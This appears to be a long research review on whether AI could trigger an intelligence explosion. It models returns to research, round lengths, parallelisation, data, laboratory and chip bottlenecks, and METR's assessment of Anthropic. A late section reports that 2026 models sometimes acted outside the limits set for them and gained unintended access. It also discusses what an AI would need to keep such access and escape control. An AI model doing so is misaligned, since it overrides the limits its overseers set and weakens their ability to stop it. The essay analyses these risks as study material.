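The 9% estimate is almost exactly at the threshold if growth is sixfold, and above it if growth is tenfold. The conclusion that AI progress cannot yet sustain its own acceleration therefore depends heavily on assuming threefold growth. Faster growth in research inputs would instead strengthen that conclusion. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on running its own coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort had grown fivefold a year instead of threefold, r would fall to 0.68 and the threshold would rise to about 22%.

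Ramez Naam (2026) is much more sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. He argues that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, whereas 15% is less than twice 9%. He credits the model by Cunningham and colleagues in his chart of the loop's strength, so the disagreement probably comes from the numbers he puts into the model.

The most likely source is the productivity gain. In their formula, the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak if each point improves research by only 1.5% to 3%. Over 16 points, that would make researchers 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive, rather than four times. These figures are plausible, since technical workers who answered a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would make the loop about 3.5 to 7 times too weak. A lower value for r would widen the gap further. Naam's range is a reasonable reading of the lower productivity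 estimates, but like the 9%, it averages over a period in which AI's usefulness was changing quickly. He acknowledges that he could be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

### Cheaper AI researchers and more capable ones

All these calculations treat software quality as a single quantity, so enough copies of a weak researcher can replace a strong one. Tadepalli separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough, and fast progress in one cannot make up for slow progress in the other.

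If AI can do half of the tasks and comes to need almost no computing power, people still have to do the other half, and under Tadepalli's central assumptions research output can rise no more than about sixfold. If AI instead learns to do every task but never needs less computing power, the company has a fixed number of AI researchers. Their progress slows as ideas get harder to find, just as it would for a fixed human staff.

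To estimate the returns to efficiency, Tadepalli averages four estimates of how quickly the computing power needed for a given task falls, and gets about 2.5-fold a year. Research staff grew about 2.4-fold a year. As continuous rates, these are 0.92 and 0.86. Dividing the first by the second gives a return of 1.07, barely above the threshold.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half of the time. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He estimates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling automates about 60% of the work people still do, so a remaining 10% would shrink to 4%. He attributes just under half of the growth in the time horizon to software and the rest to more computing power. He calculates a return to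 capability of 3.45.

This second number is uncertain because it depends on only 15 tasks that take people more than four hours. Including tasks that take more than one hour cuts the share automated by each doubling to about 30% and the return to capability to about 1.4. That return is still above 1, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle.

Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of values from the uncertain ranges, and both returns were above 1 in 49% of them. He stresses that this does not mean an explosion has a 49% chance of happening, because the ranges only reflect what researchers have published. The more robust finding is that efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the combinations.

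Even the 49% figure is too high in one respect, because the model includes the computing power that runs AI researchers but not the computing power for their experiments. Whitfill and Wu could not show that this second input is replaceable. When Tadepalli counts experiments in the growth of research inputs, the return to efficiency falls from 1.07 to 0.80. On the other hand, the model leaves out an explosion that starts from superhuman judgement, because it counts an AI that chooses experiments better than any person only as a gain in efficiency on that task.

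### The measurement that would decide the matter

Tadepalli would most like a better estimate of how quickly efficiency is growing. Knowing this would remove 45% of the uncertainty in his results, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. An explosion occurred in 85% of the fifth of combinations with the fastest efficiency growth and in none of the slowest fifth. AI companies could supply much of the missing data by publishing how much computing power they have used to train their models since 2024. If they used less than outsiders assume, their algorithms have improved more than outsiders think.

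Such figures would narrow the estimates cheaply, but they would not settle the question, because they would still cover years in which computing power was growing. Settling it requires measuring how much faster research goes when a company adds researchers and nothing else. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving teams randomly chosen amounts of research labour and experimental computing power, and suggest using AI labour in place of human labour to reduce the cost. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

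In the growth model, with the values that Chan and colleagues use, ideas get harder to find so quickly that the loop can sustain itself only if doubling research labour on fixed chips doubles the speed of progress. If labour counts for only a third of research effort, the same values imply that doubling it would make progress just 38% faster, and the loop would fade. If large experiments are irreplaceable, progress would hardly speed up at all.

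Cunningham and colleagues describe a small, related test by METR, in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as quickly as possible. METR estimates that human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but beyond a few thousand dollars a run, further spending achieved very little. The agents' results come from a single run on one narrow task. Their costs include the computing power for experiments as well as the AI's own work, so the test does not isolate the effect of extra labour.

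A proper experiment would also have to check whether improvements found in small runs still work in the largest ones. Ho and Whitfill point out that this takes enough computing power to train a leading model, so only a few organisations could do it.

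## How fast can improvement go when each round takes time?

In the growth models used to estimate r, improvement is continuous, so every small gain helps at once. In practice, a company has to finish a new system before using it to help build the next one. Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, argues that the length of these rounds determines how explosive the process can be.

### Faster than any exponential, but never infinite

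Many models of an intelligence explosion come down to one equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is ability, k is a constant, and r is the exponent on A, which differs from the returns to research effort, λ/β. In the model of automated research, the exponent equals 1 + λ − β. The exponent and λ/β are both above 1 whenever λ is greater than β, and with the values that Chan and colleagues use, both happen to be about 1.39. If λ and β were half as large, λ/β would still be 1.39 but the exponent would be about 1.2.

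When the exponent is 1, ability grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. Any exponent above 1 gives singular growth, in which ability becomes infinite within a finite time. For example, if the exponent is 2, k is 1 and ability starts at 1, the first doubling takes half a year, the next a quarter and the next an eighth, so ability becomes infinite after one year. With an exponent of 1.001, this happens later, but it still happens. The equation therefore cannot describe growth that is faster than exponential but always remains finite.

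Ord shows that other equations do allow something in between. One is

dA/dt = kA log A

Suppose k is such that log A doubles every year, and ability starts at 2. It reaches 4 after one year, 16 after two, 256 after three and 65,536 after four. Ability doubles once in the first year, twice in the second, four times in the third and eight times in the fourth. This growth eventually overtakes every exponential, but ability is still finite at every date.

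The two kinds of growth differ in whether reaching infinite ability takes a finite time. Each small gain in ability takes a time equal to the gain divided by the speed of improvement at that point. The sum of these times is finite when the speed grows as A² and infinite when it grows as A log A.

A log A growth could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each one contributed in proportion to the logarithm of that number, perhaps by learning a little from the others. Ray Kurzweil, a futurist who helped popularise the idea of a technological singularity, preferred this form because he could not see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Ord thinks it would be little more than a curiosity if improvement really were continuous, because a small amount of duplicated work could push growth out of this narrow range.

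### Improvement in separate rounds

Suppose each system takes a year to build its successor, and the gain in ability is the square of the builder's ability. Starting from 1, ability after each year is 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. If ability grew continuously under the same rule, it would become infinite at the end of the first year.

A more generous rule for the gains would not help. Five years contain five rounds, each round adds a finite amount, and five finite amounts have a finite sum. Ability can pass every finite level before a fixed date only if infinitely many rounds fit in before that date. Ord's theorem says that growth is singular if two conditions hold, and only then:

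1. The lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite total.
2. Ability would pass every finite level if the rounds went on for ever.

If the first condition fails, only a limited number of rounds can finish by any given date. If the second fails, even infinitely many rounds leave ability below some limit.

Ability can become infinite in a finite time only if the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite total. Rounds can keep getting shorter without meeting this condition, since 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 years and so on have no finite total. In one of Ord's examples, the rounds shrink in this way and each round multiplies a system's ability, A, by 2^A. A system with an ability of 10 would have a successor with an ability of 10,240, and the ability of the one after that would be a number with more than 3,000 digits, but ability would still be finite at every point in time.

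In another example the rounds shrink very slightly faster. Round n takes 1/n^1.01 times as long as the first and adds only 1/n to ability. This growth is singular, but if the first round takes a year, ability becomes infinite only after about a century. The first million rounds take more than 13 years and raise ability by only about 14 units. Knowing whether growth is singular therefore helps very little in judging how fast or dangerous it is at any point that could actually occur.

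Rounds also make no practical difference when they are short enough. If a microphone is 30 metres from the loudspeaker that plays its amplified signal, feedback builds up in steps of about a tenth of a second, and a continuous model describes it well. In AI, by contrast, some of the steps last months or years.

### What a minimum round length does

In the best-known example of singular growth, AI researchers repeatedly double the speed of the computers they run on. As in Chalmers's example of machines that design their successors, the rounds take two years, one year, six months and so on, and speed becomes infinite at year 4.

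Ord credits this example to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, whose own model, in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), was continuous and depended on spending. Solomonoff assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years, and would halve every two years once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones. If people spent $10 million a year on adding artificial scientists, the number of them would become infinite after about 11 years. With $100 million a year it would take less than five years, and with $1 million a year more than 21. Solomonoff expected the equations to break down before then, but thought growth of at least a hundredfold was very likely.

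The series that starts with two years was already circulating online when Hanson (1996) quoted Yudkowsky's version and objected that computing power is not the same as intelligence. Yudkowsky (1998) replied in *Singularity* that he had meant the series only to illustrate feedback. He agreed that the scenario was not plausible, because nothing justified assuming that the doublings would continue forever.

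Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months. The table shows speed as a multiple of its starting level.

| Year | Every doubling takes two years | Each doubling takes half as long as the last | The same, but never less than three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 3.4 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 3.7 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | infinite | 32 |
| 5 | 5.7 | – | 512 |
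| 6 | 8 | – | 8,192 |

The minimum time per round prevents a singularity, in which speed would become infinite, because only four rounds fit into a year. Speed still rises 32-fold by year 4 and 16-fold in every year after that. At the original pace a 16-fold rise takes eight years, so what used to take a year takes about six weeks. This is an intelligence explosion in the sense that years of progress happen in months.

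Ord makes the same point about danger. If AI research simply ran at ten times its old speed, with no further acceleration, society would face a decade of progress every year and have little time to learn from one system before the next arrived. Leads would also widen, so that a company three months ahead of its rival would have a twofold advantage, compared with 9% at the old pace.

A longer minimum would matter more. If no doubling could take less than a year, progress would settle at twice its original pace, which would hardly count as an explosion. However, a minimum length for each round does not limit how much ability can improve in that round. A company that could finish only one new model every three months would still increase ability 256-fold in a year if each model quadrupled it.

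Ord considers it plausible that each round will improve ability by a roughly constant percentage. Progress would then start as a slow exponential driven by people, accelerate as AI shortened the rounds, and become a fast exponential once the rounds couldn't get any shorter. During the middle phase, a model of singular growth might fit the data very well, but it would then start to fail with little warning.

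### How long rounds take now

The shortest rounds change only the scaffold. Ord estimates that designing a better one takes seconds. Testing it takes longer. The Darwin Gödel Machine averaged about one round every four hours, and AIDE² tried a rewrite about every two hours. Experiments on small models can be even quicker. Bakouch (2026), in *the era of (auto) research*, describes a contest to train a small model faster. AI agents have entered it, and each run takes 15 to 20 minutes.

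Post-training takes longer. PostTrainBench gave agents ten hours to post-train a model, but the models were small. Training a leading model from scratch can take three months or more. New chips and factories take years, and Ord thinks a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest circuits on today's chips, could take decades.

Rounds of construction may be getting longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year to the time needed to plan and build it. If the trend at the time had continued, OpenAI would have had a trillion-dollar stock of computing power in about 2030, but the added delays move that to about 2035.

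A loop of short rounds can avoid these delays only while it has something left to improve. Ord expects improvements to the scaffold to run out quickly if the model stays the same, because the scaffold is a small part of what makes an AI good at research. The three-month training run is therefore probably the most important round for a software-driven explosion.

Companies can shorten a training run by making training more efficient. If efficiency doubles, a company can train a better model in the same time or an equally good one in half the time. After four doublings, a 100-day run would take about six days if the company used all of the gain to save time.

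Faster progress also favors shorter training runs, because a run that starts later can use better algorithms. Epoch AI has studied how this limits the useful length of training. Suppose algorithms improve threefold a year, and a company with a fixed number of chips wants the best possible model by a certain date. It should start training about 11 months before that date. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, it should start only 33 days before.

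Davidson estimated the delay from retraining in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). When he assumed the first training run took 100 days, the explosion took about three times as long as it would have without retraining, and more than ten months unless he chose very extreme values. When he assumed 30 days, it took about twice as long as without retraining, and more than seven months. A separate theoretical analysis gave a smaller delay because it assumed training runs would already be very short by the time the explosion began.

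These results come from a rough model, but they suggest that retraining would delay an explosion, not prevent it. A company might also avoid some retraining by improving the same model repeatedly through post-training. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either method can go, and that there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes would hold back progress.

### How much research can happen at once

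A company with millions of AI researchers could try to shorten a round by dividing the work among them. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that there is a limit to how much this can help at any given time. In his example, a factory that makes robots cannot double its productivity in the next ten minutes, however many engineers it has, because they have to find, build and test improvements, probably several times over.

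The usual growth models have no such limit, so they give absurd results when the number of researchers suddenly jumps. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, adds a second quantity that he calls parallelization technology, meaning whatever lets researchers divide a project, work on the parts at the same time and combine the results. Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of agents is one example.

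The scarcer of the two quantities limits the research. If a company has a million AI researchers but can keep only 10,000 of them usefully busy, another million will add nothing, while better coordination might double its output. What happens after full automation then depends on how fast this capacity grows:

- If it grows at least as fast as the supply of researchers, the usual models are right.
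- If it grows more slowly than that but still faster than the technology as a whole, an explosion happens but takes longer.
- If it grows only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

If past data show that r, in the sense of returns to research effort, is below 1, software alone still cannot cause an explosion. But an r above 1 is no longer enough to predict one, because the data come from a period when, in Trammell's view, research was usually short of researchers rather than ways to coordinate them.

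Trammell gives two reasons why AI research cannot all happen at once. First, many steps in a training run depend on the results of earlier ones, so extra chips allow more experiments side by side but do not make each one finish sooner, whereas faster chips would. Second, researchers have to avoid repeating one another's work and learn from one another's results. They cannot try every possibility, because a model with 10 trillion weights, each either 0 or 1, has 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible settings, far too many even to store.

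AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, because a new copy starts with everything the others know and can read all their code and records. Trammell expects this to allow a large one-time increase in how many can work together. But copies also share the same biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. Companies may eventually be able to train AI researchers to differ from one another more than people do.

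*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that new insights come one after another, so extra copies of an AI do not produce them any sooner. This claim is too strong. When nobody knows which of twenty ideas will work, twenty researchers can test them at once and reach the next insight sooner. Faster thinking also speeds up insights, though it does not shorten a training run. An AI that thought 100 times as fast as a person could do a year's thinking in less than four days.

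In an afterthought to his 1985 paper, Solomonoff argued that a machine with n times the capacity of one scientist would do far more than n times the work, because its parts could share ideas in full detail, while people have to put theirs into words. Today's AI agents mostly exchange text, so they have only part of this advantage.

Trammell still thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion, and says hardly anyone has studied how much these limits matter. He proposes giving the same problem, such as speeding up NanoGPT training, to larger and larger groups of agents for the same length of time, to find the group size at which extra agents mostly duplicate work. Researchers could then give the agents better coordination tools and measure how much that size changes.

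### Where the rise could stop

Even with a minimum round length, improvement could continue until ability reached a ceiling. In the example with three-month doublings, a ceiling at 1,000 times the starting level would stop the rise after about five and a quarter years. A ceiling at a million times would stop it only two and a half years later. In reality, growth would probably slow as it approached the ceiling.

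Ord lists several possible limits on how far improvement could go. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and could not predict a chaotic system far ahead. The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may make much poorer use of its chips than some other kind of program. Training data may contain too little about some skills. The first system may also have weaknesses that stop the process early. Explosions that began with different designs could therefore end at very different levels, and there is no reason to assume any of them would produce an all-knowing machine.

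### What the numbers measure

The shape of a growth curve depends on the scale used to measure it. A post from Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, cites the nearly straight rise of chess programs' Elo ratings over more than 30 years as evidence against an intelligence explosion. Ord replies that Elo is a logarithmic scale, on which exponential growth appears as a straight line. That answers the claim that progress was linear, but it does not make chess an example of an explosion, because neither linear nor exponential growth reaches infinity by a fixed date and the chess programs were not designing their successors.

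Growth is singular if ability passes every finite level before some date. Singular growth is easier to recognise across scales than other faster-than-exponential growth, because the logarithm of ability also passes every finite level before that date. Other faster-than-exponential growth may look only exponential on a logarithmic scale. For example, the sequence 2, 4, 16, 256, in which each term is the square of the one before, grows faster than any exponential, but its base-2 logarithms are 1, 2, 4, 8, which grow exponentially.

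Even on an agreed scale, a short record cannot show that growth will be singular, meaning that ability would become infinite by a finite date. If ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, growth would clearly be accelerating, but if the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points each month, ability would still be finite at every date. Ord therefore suggests requiring leading AI companies to report how long their rounds take, especially for the initial training of models and post-training by trial and error.

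Some measures can become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. An AI that makes one mistake every 10 hours on average will complete about 90% of one-hour tasks without a mistake. At one mistake every 100 hours, it will complete about 99%, and at one every 1,000 hours, about 99.9%. If it then stops making mistakes, the average time between them becomes infinite, but its success rate rises only from 99.9% to 100%.

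METR's time horizon rates models by the length of task they can complete. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* projects that it would reach one month of work by the end of 2027 on the recent trend, or two years later at the slower long-run rate. The post advises against extending either trend much further, partly because the measure is not sharply defined for such long tasks. An infinite horizon might mean only that a model was perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work in the test. That model could still be poor at learning from a few examples or having original ideas, and another model might solve much harder problems with less computing power.

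A rise in efficiency also need not make any AI researcher better. Tadepalli compares it to population growth. Ord treats growth models based on efficiency as a lower bound, because a company could also use its researchers to make AI more capable. But he doubts that today's methods could master every subject even with unlimited computing power, since much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a program can check.

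## Can an AI obtain the data, experiments and resources it lacks?

Training on problems whose answers a program can check has greatly improved AI, largely because the AI produces much of the training material itself. But an AI may also need inputs that have to come from outside, such as feedback that no program can give, laboratory experiments, more chips, money, and people's permission. Whether François Chollet is right that a mind has to develop along with its surroundings therefore depends on who can supply each of these inputs, and how soon.

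An intelligence explosion requires an AI to have access to resources, keep them for the next round of improvement, and have some way of turning them into a better AI. In a protein design test described in Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), Claude models had access to up to 12,500 hours of processor time in a 48-hour session, or about 260 powerful chips running throughout. But they had no claim on the chips once the session ended, and their weights were the same afterwards, so they gained neither a lasting resource nor greater ability.

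### Data that a model can make for itself

Developers used to rely mainly on internet text and examples written by experts. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that, after 2028, the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Experts may also find it hard to write useful examples for a system that is better than they are.

One substitute is synthetic data, training material that a model generates. In mathematics and programming, developers have the model attempt a problem many times, and a program marks each attempt right or wrong. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the successful attempts more likely, and the improved model moves on to harder problems.

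Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem once in 20 tries. In 100 tries it will almost certainly succeed at least once, and on average five times. Those five solutions are valuable because the model rarely finds them, and nobody had to write them. The new information comes from the checker that picked them out. If the model succeeded only once in a million tries, 100 tries would almost always leave it with nothing to learn from, so the problems have to be hard, but not so hard that the model almost never solves them.

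The checker also has to be reliable. Out of 1,000 attempts by this model, about 50 are right and 950 are wrong. If the checker accepts all the right ones and 1% of the wrong ones, about 16% of the accepted solutions are wrong. If it accepts 10% of the wrong ones, about two-thirds of the accepted solutions are wrong, and the model trains mostly on incorrect work. Harder problems make this worse, because fewer of the attempts are right.

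Mathematics and code suit this method because their checkers are good and fast. A proof checker goes through a formal proof step by step and practically never accepts a false one. Program tests are less strict, since a faulty program can pass them all, but they usually take only seconds or minutes. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents were solving several Erdős problems a month, which are questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, some of them open for decades. It also said that most recent AI discoveries had come in fields where checking is relatively fast.

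A lack of human examples no longer limits AI in mathematics, at least for problems that people have already stated. An AI can also invent new problems and have a program check the answers, but this check doesn't show whether a problem was worth solving.

AI research has some of the same advantages, although its experiments need computing power. Researchers disagree about whether a lack of data could still hold it back. Cunningham and colleagues cite several papers that predict a shortage of high-quality data will slow progress, and one that predicts no such bottleneck because most algorithmic progress has been "data-augmenting", meaning that better algorithms get more out of the same data.

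In many other fields, no program can supply the feedback. For example, nobody can write a test that reliably tells a sound legal strategy from one that is only plausible. Developers can pay lawyers to judge the answers, which is slow and expensive. They can have another model judge them, which is quick but may be as unreliable as the checker that let through 10% of the wrong answers. Or they can wait to see who wins the case, which may take years and still not show whether the strategy was the reason. Customers also provide some feedback when they use a model, so a company gets more data as its products spread, but only as fast as its customers work.

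### Experiments that a laboratory has to run

The protein test shows how far an AI can get before it needs a laboratory. Claude had to design binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many medicines do. People chose the targets and wrote long instructions. Claude then decided where on each target the binders should attach, ran existing design programs, and selected 30 designs per target in each session. This took one or two days, whereas a specialist would traditionally have needed weeks or months for a single target.

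Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins. Anthropic says this kind of laboratory testing still takes weeks. Claude succeeded against 14 of 15 targets. Between 23% and 35% of its designs worked, depending on the set-up, compared with 10–15% in a typical campaign.

A laboratory has to test about three designs to find one that works if the success rate is 35%, and about eight if it is 12%. Better AI can therefore reduce the number of experiments needed, as Yudkowsky expected. But most of the designs still failed, and Claude could not tell in advance which ones would. For one difficult target, the laboratories could not confirm that any of the 90 designs worked.

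Faster design does not shorten testing, so testing becomes the slow step. Each cycle of design and testing still takes weeks, however capable the AI is. The company can test many designs at once, but it cannot learn from a test until that test finishes.

Some of the waiting is for people rather than for natural processes. Anthropic also gave Claude a laboratory's raw measurements of a chemical compound, and Claude analysed them in under 25 minutes, with results that closely matched the laboratory's. The laboratory had taken four days to report, although the instruments need only minutes and a chemist usually needs an hour at most for the analysis. Most of the four days must have been spent waiting for someone to get to the sample. Automation could remove much of that delay, but not the time that cells take to grow or a drug takes to show its side effects.

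Discoveries in existing data can come much sooner. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude agents had found an unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The agents' task was to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The search took 21.5 hours and 949 agent sessions (Constantin, 2026, *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*). One agent noticed a repeating pattern in the DNA beside an unusual enzyme. It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before filing one of the 19 reports that the agents submitted for people to review.

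The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic's scientists then found in the laboratory that the repeats give rise to short RNA molecules. According to Constantin, they had not yet shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on those molecules. In early October, two weeks after the announcement, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) still described the system's function as unknown. The search was fast because biologists had already collected the DNA, but finding out what the enzyme does requires new data.

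Scientists also disagree about how much of the discovery was Claude's own. Anthropic says its scientists gave only high-level direction. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports the doubts of Mario Rodríguez Mestre, an expert at the University of Copenhagen, who said his team had been sharing its research with Claude and the new finding matched their work. He did not allege deliberate copying. According to Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Mestre thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them.

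This dispute matters a great deal to whether an AI can choose a promising question, but less to what it can obtain. Even by Anthropic's account, people set the task, supplied the database, reviewed the reports and ran the laboratory tests.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

If data and feedback are plentiful in some fields and scarce in others, AI may improve very unevenly. Cunningham and colleagues model this by separating narrow capability, which helps improve algorithms, from broad capability, which makes AI useful in the rest of the economy. In their model, only narrow capability feeds back into AI research, so the feedback loop can accelerate even if broad capability does not.

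Whether broad capability keeps up with algorithms depends on how much it gains from each improvement in them. Suppose the loop has a strength of 1.2, where anything above 1 means that algorithms improve at a rising percentage rate, and each 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency reduces the benefit to broad capability from the next 1% rise by 0.3%. The combined figure for broad capability is then 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, which is below 1, so its improvement slows. Once efficiency has risen a hundredfold, algorithms are improving about 2.5 times as fast as at the start, while broad capability is improving at 63% of its original rate.

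A shortage of data could leave AI superhuman at some tasks but not others. Developers might be able to produce a superhuman optimiser of algorithms with today's methods, since computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation tasks. The same methods might not produce a superhuman manager or surgeon, because there is too little data on those jobs to learn from.

Cunningham and colleagues call the clean split a strong simplification. Progress could accelerate in much of mathematics and programming as well as AI research, since these are also easily checked, and might eventually spread to other tasks. For example, a better algorithm might let a model learn surgery from far fewer operations. The narrow advance would then make up for missing data, although people would still have to record those operations.

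In their model, economic output also depends on broad capability, and output pays for chips and data. A purely narrow acceleration would therefore bring in little money to remove the shortages that kept it narrow. In practice the problem is probably milder, because companies already earn money from programming, which counts as narrow.

### Chips and money

An AI can obtain more computing power in several ways, some much faster than others. It can write code that gets more work out of the chips it already uses, and benefit as soon as the code runs. A company can rent more chips within hours or days if a supplier has some to spare. Renting is quick because the chips already exist, but this also means that the whole industry can't grow this way, though one company can by outbidding others. A company can also use its AI to help design better chips, but those take years to arrive.

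*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published by Forethought, distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms and data while the chips stay the same. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots make more chips, which eventually requires building more factories, machinery and power supplies. An explosion could run on the first loop alone, on the first two, or on all three, which would be a full industrial explosion. Each added loop removes a shortage that could stop the earlier ones, but takes longer to complete a cycle.

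The loops can strengthen one another. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive. In the model, growth becomes explosive when the combined feedback is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if no single loop is strong enough to do so alone.

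Suppose the software loop and the chip loop each have a strength of 0.8, so that a 10% improvement in chips makes further chip improvements arrive about 8% faster. That is too little to maintain the percentage growth rate, so either loop alone would slow down. Now suppose that better chips also speed up software research, and that better software speeds up chip research by the same amount.

| Effect of each loop on the other | Combined strength | Growth rate after both have improved tenfold, compared with the start |
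|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 63% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 79% |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 126% |

Two loops that both fall short of 1 can therefore accelerate together if the product of their cross effects exceeds the product of their shortfalls. Here each shortfall is 0.2, so the product of the cross effects has to be more than 0.04. Help in only one direction is never enough, because the product is then zero. If better software improved chip design but better chips did nothing for software research, growth would still slow down.

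Higher output also pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues fully automated software research and only 5% of research in other sectors, which produced a singularity within six years. A singularity cannot literally happen, but the result suggests that a little automation elsewhere can matter a great deal once software research needs no people. They also find that bottlenecks do not change the result as long as AI takes over further tasks quickly enough. That condition is hard to meet in chip production, where the remaining tasks include building factories and installing machines.

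Money may already matter at the scale of one company. Cunningham and colleagues extend their condition for self-sustaining acceleration to include what a company buys with the revenue from better models. Three strengths then have to add up to more than 1:

software loop + spending on training + spending on research > 1

Their estimate of a 9% research gain per point, against the 15% needed, puts the software loop at about 0.6. The other two terms depend on how much more a better model earns. If a model trained with 10% more computing power brings in 2% more revenue, the training term is 0.2, leaving data aside. If the return to research is 1 and computing power makes up two-thirds of research costs, the research term is about 0.13, for a total of 0.93. If the model brings in 3% more revenue instead, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates.

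So a software loop that is too weak by itself might become strong enough once revenue buys more chips. The calculation assumes that the company's purchases keep pace with its revenue and do not push up prices, which is reasonable for one company but not for a whole industry buying from the same few chipmakers. It also does not estimate how long this would take. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the software loop, which is partly why their main estimate leaves those loops out.

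### Permission and lasting control

People control access to nearly all of these inputs. During the protein test, they approved Claude's requests to use the network, kept the infrastructure running and ordered the finished designs from the laboratories. Such approvals may take seconds or minutes, but approval for a power station or a new drug can take years, even if an AI prepares a perfect application. Anthropic says many obstacles to faster drug development have more to do with policy and operations than with scientific ability. Chan and colleagues list regulation and the supply of specialised materials among the reasons even superhuman AI might not greatly accelerate technology.

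An AI can make people more likely to cooperate with it by being useful. This is why companies have given models access to their workplaces without the models having to seek it. It is the easiest way for an AI's situation to improve, and it depends on people continuing to think that they benefit.

Models in 2026 sometimes acted outside the limits people had set for them, which shows that a model can gain access nobody meant to give it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of the cases it covers as minimal. Such cases do not show that a model can keep this access, since the owner of a computer can usually shut out an intruder after noticing one. To keep it, the model would need a continuing supply of computing power and electricity that other people did not cut off.

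Chan and colleagues warn that more capable systems might form networks outside their developers' control that persist and are hard to contain. Such networks would be dangerous even if the systems became no more intelligent. To start an intelligence explosion, the systems would also have to run experiments and train better successors, and training a leading model currently uses a very large number of chips for months.

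A company that wants to automate its research has a much easier task. It already has contracts for chips and electricity, staff who can order experiments and sign agreements, and the means to train a new model on what the last one produced. Its AI only has to do good research. Because the AI depends on the company for everything else, managers can stop the loop by refusing to pay for the next training run, as long as they still decide who gets the chips.

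## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

An AI company can find out whether its models are speeding up their own development, but outsiders rarely see the figures. In August 2026 Anthropic let METR examine its figures. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) describes what METR found, and is the most detailed outside look so far at research inside a leading AI company.

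### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR sent the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR could not freely explore Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

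METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, without mentioning that the estimate covered only well-specified tasks. This limit matters because AI learns fastest on tasks with clear answers, and METR considers the link to wider real-world ability uncertain.

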